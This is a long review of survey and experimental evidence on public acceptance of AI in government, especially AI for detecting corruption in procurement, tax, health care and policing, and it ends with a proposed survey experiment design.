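Surveys about anti-corruption AI are rare, so agencies have to rely on evidence from tax, welfare, policing and health care. This is reasonable only if people who accept AI in one part of the state also accept it in another. The best experiment on this covered tax, welfare and bail, not corruption. Its results suggest that people react similarly to AI's risks in each sector, but trust AI more where human officials perform badly.

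### Comparing studies from different sectors

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025, reports that people tend to support AI that adds to human skill, such as software that helps doctors diagnose patients. They are more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance.

These results are a weak basis for ranking sectors. Researchers who study hospitals and those who study the police usually ask different people different questions about different systems, so a gap between their results might come from the wording. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on ordinary surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments. The reviewers counted 29 studies on security, 26 on health care and 21 on public administration, but corruption was not among the topics they counted.

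Studies of a sector also tend to cover AI that deals with the public, whereas an anti-corruption tool monitors the people who work there. Patients might like software that reads X-rays, but that is weak evidence about whether they would accept software that looks for surgeons who take bribes to move people up a waiting list. A tax authority could likewise use AI to check citizens' returns or its own inspectors.

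### Delegation and the loss of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, compared three sectors in a single experiment. They started from principal-agent theory, a social science account of delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may not do what the principal wants, as when a car owner pays for repairs she cannot check. In a democracy, citizens are the ultimate principals. They delegate to politicians, who delegate to officials, and using AI adds another step to this chain.

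In the standard theory, agents cause trouble because they are lazy or selfish. AI has no interests of its own, but Wuttke and colleagues argue that biased data or badly chosen objectives can still lead it away from what the principal wants. The theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms, whereas a government may have to accept whatever a vendor sells. The researchers derive three problems from this:

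- People may be unable to assess how the system decides, for example because the vendor keeps the formula for a risk score secret.
- The government may come to depend on the system, perhaps because an audit office has dismissed the staff who knew how to examine a tender.
- People may be unable to contest a decision and get it changed.

They predict that AI in government could suffer "failure by success". Early gains in speed encourage a government to use AI more widely, which makes the three problems more visible and turns the public against it.

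### The experiment on tax, welfare and bail

The researchers surveyed 1,201 people in Britain through Prolific, an online panel, and analysed answers from 1,198. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Each participant read about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, in random order. The researchers call the bail case law enforcement, but bail is a court's decision about whether a defendant must await trial in jail, so the experiment did not cover policing.

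For each sector, participants read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. In the first, people did the work, with some delays, mistakes or inconsistency. In the second, AI made the work faster or more consistent. The other three repeated these benefits and each added a paragraph about one of the problems. For example, in the version about contesting tax decisions, an official had to sign each assessment but had no time to check it, and AI also handled the first stage of any objection.

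Participants then rated their trust in the government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows average ratings, calculated from the researchers' separate model for each sector.

| Description | Trust: tax | Trust: welfare | Trust: bail | Loss of control: tax | Loss of control: welfare | Loss of control: bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
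| People do the work | 3.31 | 2.97 | 3.26 | 3.98 | 4.24 | 4.21 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.72 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.64 |
| AI, government depends on it | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.69 | 5.48 | 5.44 | 5.41 |
| AI, hard to contest | 2.74 | 2.77 | 2.85 | 5.42 | 5.38 | 5.22 |
| AI, hard to assess | 2.66 | 2.57 | 2.75 | 5.48 | 5.58 | 5.37 |

Reading only about AI's benefits raised trust by 0.5 points on average, but also raised people's sense of losing control over the government by 0.36. When the description included a risk, trust fell about half a point below its level with human officials, and the sense of losing control rose by more than a point.

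Wuttke and colleagues describe these effects as robust in every sector, which slightly overstates the results. In welfare, trust was not significantly lower than with human officials when participants read that the government depended on AI or that its decisions were hard to contest. Reading only about benefits increased participants' sense of losing control, but in welfare this increase was not quite significant.

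Trust was nearly the same in all three sectors under each of the four AI descriptions, so people do not seem to have been more relaxed about the risks in welfare. Welfare differed mainly because trust was lowest there when people did the work. In that description, claims took four to six weeks, or several months in a recession, while applicants urgently needed money, so AI was compared with a less appealing alternative. The gap is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

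The researchers also asked whether the state should use more or less AI. Based on their models, about 55% wanted more AI after reading about human officials in welfare, compared with 45% in tax and 32% in bail. When participants read that the government had come to depend on AI, roughly 70% wanted less of it in every sector. Hearing about a serious drawback can therefore reduce the differences between sectors.

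Individuals also answered fairly consistently across sectors. In the researchers' combined model of this question, stable differences between people account for about 55% of the variation that the descriptions do not explain, and differences between sectors account for less than 1%. Someone who wants less AI after reading about tax will probably also want less after reading about bail. However, all the questions were about the government or the state in general, which made it easy to give the same answer three times.

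AI also did a different task in each sector. It checked tax returns for typing errors and missing entries, processed whole welfare claims, and gave a risk score in bail cases. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the sector from the effect of the task.

The paragraphs about risks were also vivid and one-sided, and one ended by calling the tax office a dehumanised bureaucracy. Participants may have been reacting to a persuasive warning that a government could answer in a real debate. The researchers also did not follow anyone over time, so the results fit the prediction of failure by success but do not show that it happens.

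### Speed and wrongful rejections in welfare

In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked 987 Americans in February 2022 to weigh faster welfare decisions against more mistakes, a trade-off the British experiment did not test. Public servants would take eight weeks to decide a claim. AI would be one to six weeks faster but would raise the rate of wrongful rejections by 5 to 30 percentage points. Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

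About half of the participants answered for themselves, while the rest answered as they imagined the other group would, with claimants taking the view of non-claimants and vice versa. Those who answered for themselves would rate a system about the same if it became a week faster and 2.4 points less accurate. This does not mean that they preferred either version to a public servant.

In a second study that September, 1,462 people in Britain considered Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, with a normal wait of four weeks. They accepted a 5-point increase in mistakes to save a week, twice the increase Americans accepted. A week was a quarter of the British wait but only an eighth of the American one, and people in both countries accepted an increase of about 5 points to cut the wait by a quarter. People may therefore judge speed by the share of the delay that AI removes.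 When the AI was just as fast and accurate as public servants, British participants still slightly preferred public servants, with an average rating of 45.4.

People who claimed benefits were less willing to let AI decide. Their ratings averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants' in the United States and 5.7 points lower in Britain. These gaps are modest, and differences in income or age might explain part of them, since people can't be randomly assigned to need welfare.

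Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 in the British one, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost perfectly. Non-claimants who knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits before or expected to claim soon guessed no more accurately than other non-claimants.

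This is a problem for any poll that mostly reaches people whom the system will never flag. Claimants made up 20% of the American sample, so their lower ratings reduced the overall average by only about 1.2 points. Firms that bid for public contracts employ far fewer people. If 20 of 1,000 respondents worked for these firms and rated an automatic freeze on awards 30 points lower than everyone else, the average would fall by 0.6 points. The agency could report broad public support without noticing that nearly every supplier objected. Asking the other 980 to imagine being a supplier might not help much, because non-claimants did badly at a similar task.

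An agency should therefore survey suppliers and junior officials separately, but it should not treat their answers exactly like those of welfare claimants. A claimant who needs money benefits from a faster decision but also bears the risk of a wrong one. With an anti-corruption tool, the public gets most of the benefit and the supplier bears most of the risk, so the public and suppliers may disagree more. Corrupt suppliers also have a reason to oppose a system that works. Suppliers' views are more useful for deciding how much notice to give or how quickly to hear an appeal than for deciding whether to look for corruption.

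### Regulation and personal AI agents

Two larger comparisons from 2026 cover more sectors or countries but measure different things. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

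Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage, and this preference was about equally strong in all three sectors. Views on who should make the rules depended more on the context. People preferred governments to companies for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves, while respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

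These answers concern how to regulate AI, not whether the state should use it. A person who wants strict safety rules for police software might support its use or might hope the rules will prevent it. The results still suggest that people apply similar priorities in different sectors, as in the British experiment.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had already used AI about delegating 45 personal and work tasks to AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task without further instructions. None of the tasks were done by a government. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work.

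Participants who wanted at least some help from AI also described how it should do the task. In 48% of the answers that the researchers could classify, participants asked AI to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. Participants explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override the result in only 8.8% of these answers. Many may have taken that right for granted, because someone who lets an agent book her flight can cancel the booking and stop using the agent. A supplier flagged by a procurement agency can't cancel the flag or opt out of the system, so willingness to use a personal agent is poor evidence of willingness to live under a government's system.

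### Which sectors people think are corrupt

People might want AI to have more authority in sectors they consider corrupt. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, measures those perceptions but not attitudes to anti-corruption AI. According to the European Commission, 71% of EU respondents in 2026 thought corruption was widespread in their country.

MaltaToday's *67% of Maltese see corruption in building permits sector, highest in EU* reports that 39% of EU respondents thought corruption was widespread among officials who award public tenders, one of the highest shares for any group. The figure was 36% for officials who issue building permits and 28% for those who issue business permits, but only 18% for courts, 15% each for prosecutors and welfare authorities, and 13% for education.

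For other sectors, Eurobarometer's *Citizen's Attitudes towards Corruption in the EU in 2024* (2024) gives 27% for health care, 24% for police and customs together, and 18% for tax authorities. These figures are two years older but probably still roughly accurate, since none of the figures for the seven sectors above changed by more than 2 points between the two surveys.

Answers vary widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Euronews (2025) reports that in the 2025 survey, half of Bulgarian respondents named the police as the main offenders, while 61% of Greeks thought corruption was widespread among officials who issue business permits. In Malta, 67% of respondents in 2026 thought corruption was widespread in building permits. *Eurobarometer 2026* (Anti-Corruption Portal, 2026) lists health care, police and customs, politicians and courts among the sectors that people in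 Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia most often consider corrupt.

Perceptions are also a poor measure of how much corruption there is. Only 5% of EU respondents had experienced or witnessed corruption in the previous year, compared with 26% in those four candidate countries. Most people have never bid for a public contract, so their opinion of tenders probably comes largely from the news.

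### Four possible explanations

Acceptance may differ between sectors partly because some errors do more harm than others. In the British experiment, people were least keen on more AI after reading about bail, where a mistake can put someone in jail, but keenest after reading about welfare, where a mistake can leave a family without money for food. Dong and colleagues varied how often AI made mistakes, but none of these researchers varied the harm from a single mistake while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could test this in procurement by comparing a false flag that delays an award by ten days with one that bars the firm from tenders for three years.

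Researchers have tested more directly whether the chance to appeal makes AI decisions more acceptable, and their results conflict. In the permit experiment described earlier, people clearly preferred systems that allowed an appeal. Participants in the experiment on tax, welfare and bail also felt less in control when decisions were hard to contest. But when Dong and colleagues told some British participants that a person would hear appeals, those participants believed it but were no more willing to let AI decide.

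These results are compatible if people assume they can appeal unless told otherwise. Mentioning the right to appeal would then change little, while removing it would reduce support. But the description of hard-to-contest decisions also mentioned staff cuts or a lack of human review, so the missing appeal may not be what bothered people. And although appeals seem to affect support within a sector, nobody has shown that they explain why support differs between sectors. Hard-to-contest decisions affected people's sense of control to a fairly similar degree for tax, welfare and bail.

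Another explanation is that people object less when AI monitors someone powerful. The German survey on fraudsters and benefits did not rule this out. The gap between claimants and non-claimants shows that a person's own position matters, but both groups judged the same system for the same claimants. None of these experiments randomly varied who was under suspicion.

Perceived corruption is also an untested explanation, and its effect could go either way. People who think tender officials take bribes may want software to replace them, or may assume the same officials will rig the software. The British experiment could hardly have detected either reaction, because its human officials were slow, tired or inconsistent, but never bribed. Its sectors also have similar reputations for corruption. In an EU survey that no longer includes Britain, 15% to 18% of respondents considered corruption widespread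 in welfare, courts and tax authorities.

Researchers could test whether perceived corruption affects acceptance by describing the same procurement agency and software to all respondents, then telling half that auditors had found kickbacks in one in five contracts and the other half that they had found them in one in a hundred. This would vary perceived corruption while keeping the sector, the task and the harm from a mistake the same.

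### Procurement, health care, police and tax

The table shows how little of this evidence comes from the sectors where anti-corruption agencies might use AI.

| Sector | EU respondents who think corruption is widespread | What researchers have tested | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 39% (2026) | None of the four explanations; permits are the nearest comparison | All four |
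| Health care | 27% (2024) | None of the four | All four |
| Police | 24%, including customs (2024) | Difficulty of contesting decisions, but only for bail | Severity, who is watched, perceived corruption |
| Tax | 18% (2024) | Difficulty of contesting decisions, for ordinary tax returns | Severity, who is watched, perceived corruption |

The best evidence comes from the tax sector, but it concerns AI that checks taxpayers. If an agency used similar software to find inspectors who settle large tax debts for suspiciously small sums, most taxpayers would have nothing to fear from it. They would probably accept it at least as readily as AI that checks taxpayers, though the inspectors might be much less willing to accept it.

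In health care, acceptance may depend heavily on what the software does after it detects possible corruption. Few patients would object to a list of hospitals that overpay for medicines. More might object to an automatic freeze on the purchases, because a ten-day delay that would only annoy drivers waiting for a new road could leave a hospital without insulin. Even people who think the hospital's managers are corrupt may want a person to decide on the freeze.

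The evidence on policing could easily mislead an anti-corruption agency, because people who worry about police surveillance are thinking of software that the police use on the public. Some of them might welcome software that checks officers' bank accounts for bribes, while others may distrust any system that links bank records, whoever it targets. Their view may also depend on whether the police run the system.

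Procurement has a bad reputation, and citizens have little direct contact with the officials involved. The German surveys on fraud detection suggest that most people would accept software that lists suspicious tenders, but they might easily change their minds. In the British experiment, a single paragraph about dependence on AI turned most participants against using more of it. A newspaper story about an honest builder bankrupted by the software could have a similar effect.

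## How distrust of officials and the choice of operator change acceptance

If people who think officials are corrupt were willing to hand more decisions to software, letting AI act without officials would be easier to justify politically. If people trusted the same software more when a watchdog group ran it than when a ministry did, the case for citizens' tools would also be stronger. There is more evidence that distrust of officials makes people willing to rely on software than that people trust it more when a watchdog runs it, but much of the evidence on distrust comes from shopping, hiring and welfare rather than anti-corruption work.

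### Perceived corruption and the comparison with people

"Algorithm aversion" can mean ignoring a machine's advice or, more generally, a reluctance to let software decide. In *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2024), Castelo, a marketing scholar at the University of Alberta, concludes that this reluctance weakens when people perceive corruption. That is the most direct support for the first claim, and it fits the Russian poll in which supporters of replacing officials said AI does not take bribes.

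People can become less averse to AI decisions and still oppose them, however. If news of a scandal raised support for automatic freezes on contracts from 20% to 35%, perceived corruption would have reduced aversion, but most people would still oppose the freezes. A general effect on aversion also doesn't show how much authority people would give to AI. Someone who has lost faith in auditors might let software choose which contracts the auditors examine without wanting it to accuse anyone.

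Perceived corruption could matter partly because people judge a machine against the person it would replace. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a pre-registered experiment on this with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants estimated how likely AI systems and human recruiters were to discriminate against them when they applied for a public-sector job. The researchers randomly varied which question came first.

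People who thought about AI first worried more about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who thought about human recruiters first worried less about discrimination by AI. Florian Stoeckel, the Exeter professor who presented the results, said such comparisons could make people more open to AI in some contexts, but that citizens would not necessarily prefer it.

The experiment concerned discrimination, not corruption, and it measured worry rather than willingness to give AI authority. If bribery has the same effect, a poll will find less worry about AI if it asks about corrupt officials first. A government that wanted public backing for an automated system could exploit this without writing a misleading question.

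People's preference between a human official and AI also depends on who the official is. In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao and Wright (2022) ran a conjoint experiment in which participants chose whether a human official or an AI reviewer should check welfare applications. Participants of all races generally preferred a Black woman with five to six years of training. When Black participants could not have a Black official, they had no clear preference between other officials and AI. Participants in general expected AI to be more efficient but less able to treat applicants equitably.

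People preferred one kind of official to AI but viewed AI and another kind about equally. By analogy, they might prefer an auditor with a reputation for honesty to AI, but prefer AI to an auditor they expect to ask for money. This is only a guess about corruption, because Gaozhao and Wright did not vary the officials' honesty and checking a welfare form is a low-stakes task. But it suggests that a survey question about "AI or an official" will get different answers in Denmark and in a country caught in a corruption trap, even if people in both places think the same about AI.

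People may also change their minds once the machine has decided something. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested whether people would want an algorithm to decide how to redistribute money because it is impartial. Most participants preferred the algorithm to a person, though this alone does not show that impartiality was the reason. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports that participants were still happier with decisions people made, regardless of how fair or correct those decisions were. An agency could therefore introduce an automatic system with public approval and lose that approval once the system starts making decisions.

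### Fewer ulterior motives

The best evidence on why people might prefer software to a person with something to gain comes from business ethics. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on companies that check whether they meet ethical standards, for example in their factories. In each of the first three, some participants read that an AI system did the checking, and others read that a person did. The AI and the person had the same training and did the same checks. Participants also learned that the company tied its executives' pay to profits, which gave executives a reason to overlook abuses.

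The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. For the bank, the rating combines willingness to become a customer with how appropriate the checking seemed.

| Company | Participants | AI checks | Person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |

Participants in the bank experiment also rated how strongly they suspected the checker of ulterior motives. The AI scored 3.02 and the person 4.36, and a statistical analysis linked the lower suspicion of the AI to the better ratings of the bank. This link is weaker evidence than the ratings themselves, because people who already liked the idea of AI checks may have judged the AI's motives more kindly.

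None of these companies was a public authority, and no participant risked an accusation. The preference also ranged from about a third of a point for shoes to a full point for the bank. Still, participants preferred AI in the milk and T-shirt scenarios even though flagging a decision for a compliance problem would stop the company's operations.

The human checker in the experiments had a built-in conflict of interest, so the results are more relevant to a corruption trap than to an ordinary audit office. They do not show that people would prefer AI to an outside inspector whose salary doesn't depend on her findings. If people would not, a government could get the same public support by hiring independent inspectors.

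### Checking a rule and making a moral judgement

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on AI judges described earlier, in which people trusted human judges more. Nyilasy and colleagues explain such differences by distinguishing moral compliance from moral decision-making. Compliance means applying a rule that someone else has settled, which requires consistency and a lack of self-interest. People readily attribute both to software. Moral decision-making means working out what is right, and many people think this requires a human mind capable of compassion and ethical awareness.

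Suppose the law forbids an official to award a road contract to a company that her brother owns. Parliament has already decided that such an award is wrong, so software only has to match the official's family records with the company register. An honest person with the same records would get the same answer. The main risk is that the person checking has an interest in the outcome, so replacing that person with software looks like an improvement.

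Now suppose a landslide has cut off a hospital, and only the brother's firm has the machines to reopen the road. The official signs the contract, which saves lives, and her brother makes a normal profit. She has broken the rule, but whether she deserves a prison sentence, a reprimand or thanks depends on how much weight the emergency should carry. Honest people could disagree about that, and the software's lack of family ties doesn't help it decide.

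Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Let the Machine Decide* that consumers often assume algorithms are less effective at tasks that seem subjective. Acceptance may therefore depend on how a system is described. People might welcome one that "checks whether a bidder belongs to an official's relative" and oppose one that "decides whether an official abused her position", even if both compare the same two registers and produce the same list.

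An agency could take advantage of this by describing judgements as rules. For example, a law might forbid "unreasonably high" prices, and a programmer might translate this as any price more than 40% above the estimate. The software applies a clear rule, but choosing 40% was a judgement, and it may harm honest suppliers in remote areas. People who accept the check because it looks objective may not realise that somebody chose the number.

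Most risk scores don't fit the description of compliance either, because a high score doesn't mean the software has found a broken rule. The preference for AI in the compliance experiments is therefore better evidence about simple checks, such as Ukraine's comparison of asset declarations with property registers, than about machine learning tools that rank officials by how likely they are to be corrupt.

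### Distrust of the state's machine

People who distrust the state may also distrust any AI it uses. The welfare study by Dong and colleagues provides some evidence of this. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that the more participants resented AI in welfare decisions, the less they trusted the governments that used it, whether or not they claimed benefits themselves.

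The correlation could have several causes. Distrust of a government might make people resent its software, or resenting the software might make them trust the government less. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment on tax, welfare and bail, reading about the risks of AI lowered trust, which shows that the second explanation is possible. Neither study tested whether people who distrust officials reject a tool meant to catch those officials.

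The compliance experiments also show that people can come to suspect software of ulterior motives. In the fourth experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the company's checker had put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. This raised the average rating of the AI's ulterior motives from 2.89 to 4.84. People still suspected a human checker with the same record slightly more, at 5.34, but the AI with a bad record scored higher than the person in the bank experiment, who had no known record.

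Distrust of officials could make citizens more willing to accept AI, but this effect could disappear if they equally distrust whoever controls the software. Suppose a citizen thinks there is an 80% chance that the official who handles a tender is honest, and an 80% chance that whoever controls the software is honest. On honesty alone, she has no reason to prefer either. She then reads that officials like this one have taken bribes, and her estimate for the official falls to 50%, which gives the software a 30-point advantage. But if she reads that the ministry that bought the software took the bribes too, both estimates fall to 50% and the advantage disappears.

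These numbers are invented, and people rarely reason so neatly, but the example suggests that perceived corruption should increase support for automation only when people think the software's operators are not part of the corruption. The case for taking decisions away from officials also holds in practice only if the operators are not part of it. A government that a scandal has made unpopular may therefore find that citizens agree its officials are corrupt but still reject the software it proposes.

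Albania would be a good place to separate the two reactions. The government presented Diella as an answer to favouritism, and prosecutors then investigated the managers of the agency that developed it. A poll that asked Albanians only whether they approved of Diella could not show whether supporters back it because they distrust tender officials or because they like the prime minister. It also could not show whether opponents dislike AI, the agency or the government.

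A more useful poll would ask people to rate separately the honesty of the officials who award tenders and of the agency that runs the software. It would then ask who should score the bids: an official, software run by that agency, or software run by a body outside the government. If people who distrust tender officials tend to support the outside body but not the agency, the calculation above is probably close to how people think. The poll should also record which party respondents voted for, because supporters and opponents of the government may judge the same system very differently.

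### The sheriff and the FBI

An American experiment tested more directly whether the operator matters. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,198 people between November 2021 and January 2022, after registering their hypotheses. Each participant read one of eight descriptions of AI in policing, which varied in three respects:

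- The operator was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- The tool either predicted where crime was likely to happen or reviewed cases to detect misconduct by officers.
- Half the descriptions added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

All eight descriptions mentioned critics' worries about errors and privacy. Participants then answered four questions on five-point scales.

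Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool, by 0.14 points, and to share personal data to make it more accurate, by 0.12. But support for using the tool was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly on the side of opposition.

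The operator therefore affected people's trust more than their support for using the tool. Similarly, with citizens' tools, people might trust a watchdog group to run a bot responsibly and still not want any bot to post the names of suspected officials.

The sheriff's advantage also depended on respondents' party. Republicans trusted the sheriff with AI 0.64 points more than the FBI, and strong Republicans 0.58 points more, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff 0.09 points less. Schiff and colleagues note that most American sheriffs identify as Republicans and call for research on how this affects the results. A citizens' group with close ties to the opposition could divide the public in the same way, so giving the tools to citizens might only partly solve the problem of trust.

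The experiment also bears on whether people object less when AI monitors someone powerful, a question that the studies of tax, welfare and bail left open. The researchers expected people to prefer AI that monitors police officers to AI that helps them police the public, but found almost no difference on average. Modest evidence suggested that Democrats leaned towards monitoring the police and Republicans towards predictive policing, so their preferences may partly cancel out in the average.

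This doesn't rule out an effect of power, because the two tools also did different things. One predicted where crime would occur, while the other examined what particular officers had done. People might approve of scrutinizing officers but dislike software judging individuals. Much police misconduct also isn't corruption, such as unreported use of force. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the public will accept an intrusive tool just because it is aimed at officials.

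Participants did not react to being told that the agency lacked resources and expertise. Those shortages should affect how well the tool works, because an agency with nobody who understands its software is more likely to mishandle false positives. Public approval is therefore poor evidence that an agency is ready to use an anti-corruption tool.

### A government or a citizens' group

The sheriff and the FBI both belong to the state, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a tool run by citizens. Schiff and colleagues attribute the sheriff's advantage to closeness, since local officials know the community and deal with its residents more often. If they are right, people might trust parents who monitor the building of a village school more than a national organisation in the capital, although both are citizens' groups. People could also trust a local council more than either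 group.

Supporters of citizens' tools often stress openness instead, because people have reason to suspect that secret government software protects the government's friends. The argument is plausible, but the policing experiment did not vary secrecy, and the available evidence on it is indirect.

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, participants judged proposals for algorithms in government. They found the proposals more acceptable when the people affected received notice, an explanation and a chance of a hearing, and when a person was involved in the decision. People who want explanations would probably also dislike secret systems.

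However, those features are different from open code. Armenia's Corruption Prevention Commission, for example, keeps its full algorithm secret but lets the officials it flags respond. A citizens' group could publish all its code and still accuse a politician online without warning her. On this evidence, the public might prefer the secretive agency because it lets suspects respond.

Where the data comes from could also reduce trust in citizens' tools. Köbis and colleagues argue that leaks that violate privacy make anti-corruption work seem less legitimate, even when the people exposed may be corrupt. Anonymous reports from the public may also be false, so the Indian website Ipaidabribe, which has collected more than 197,000 reports of bribes, does not let users name individual culprits. These risks suggest that trust in citizens' tools depends on how each group behaves, not just on whether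 it is outside government.

### An experiment on task, sector, authority and operator

One survey experiment could test both claims by describing cases that vary independently in four respects. Even small effects would matter, because Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues found that 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries were divided over the use of algorithms in government.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
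| Task | Report a suspicious case to auditors; publish a warning before the state spends the money; file a complaint with a prosecutor |
| Sector | Public contracts; health care; police; tax |
| Authority | The system waits for a person's approval; it acts at once and a person can withdraw the action; it acts with nobody involved |
| Operator | A government agency; a citizens' group |

The three tasks stand for detection, prevention and prosecution, and a citizens' group could carry out each task in many countries. If the cases included freezing a contract or bringing a charge, people might reject the citizens' version only because private groups have no such powers. Researchers would have to study those decisions separately, with a government as the only operator.

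The factors give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 different cases. If 3,000 people each judged six of them, the researchers would have 18,000 answers, or 250 per case. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the margin of error for the difference between two sets of n answers is about

1.96 × √(0.5 / n).

Comparing all 9,000 answers about governments with all 9,000 about citizens' groups would give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing the operators within one task, with 3,000 answers on each side, would give about 2.5 points. Comparing them in one exact case, such as automatic warnings about hospital spending, would give almost 9 points. The experiment could therefore measure the main effects and simpler combinations well, but any single case only roughly. The real margins would differ somewhat because each person answers six times.

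To test the effect of distrust, the researchers could add the comparison suggested earlier, in which half the participants first read that kickbacks are common and the other half read that they are rare. If perceived corruption only makes people prefer machines, those who read that kickbacks are common should accept more automatic action from both the government and the citizens' group. If it also makes them distrust the government's machine, their acceptance should rise for the citizens' group but stay the same or fall for the government.

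To test the effect of secrecy separately, the researchers could tell a random half of participants that outsiders can inspect the software, whoever runs it, and tell the other half that outsiders cannot. If the citizens' group has a 10-point advantage over the government when the software is secret and none when it is open, the government could gain as much trust by publishing its code as by handing the tool to the group. If the advantage stays at 10 points, people trust the group for some other reason, such as its independence.

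All the descriptions should give the same error rate and the same right of reply. Otherwise participants may assume that a ministry has better data or that volunteers make more mistakes, and the researchers would be measuring those assumptions.

The experiment would have to run in countries with very different levels of corruption. One sentence about kickbacks is unlikely to change the views of someone who has paid bribes for years, and someone in a country with little corruption, such as Denmark, may not believe it.
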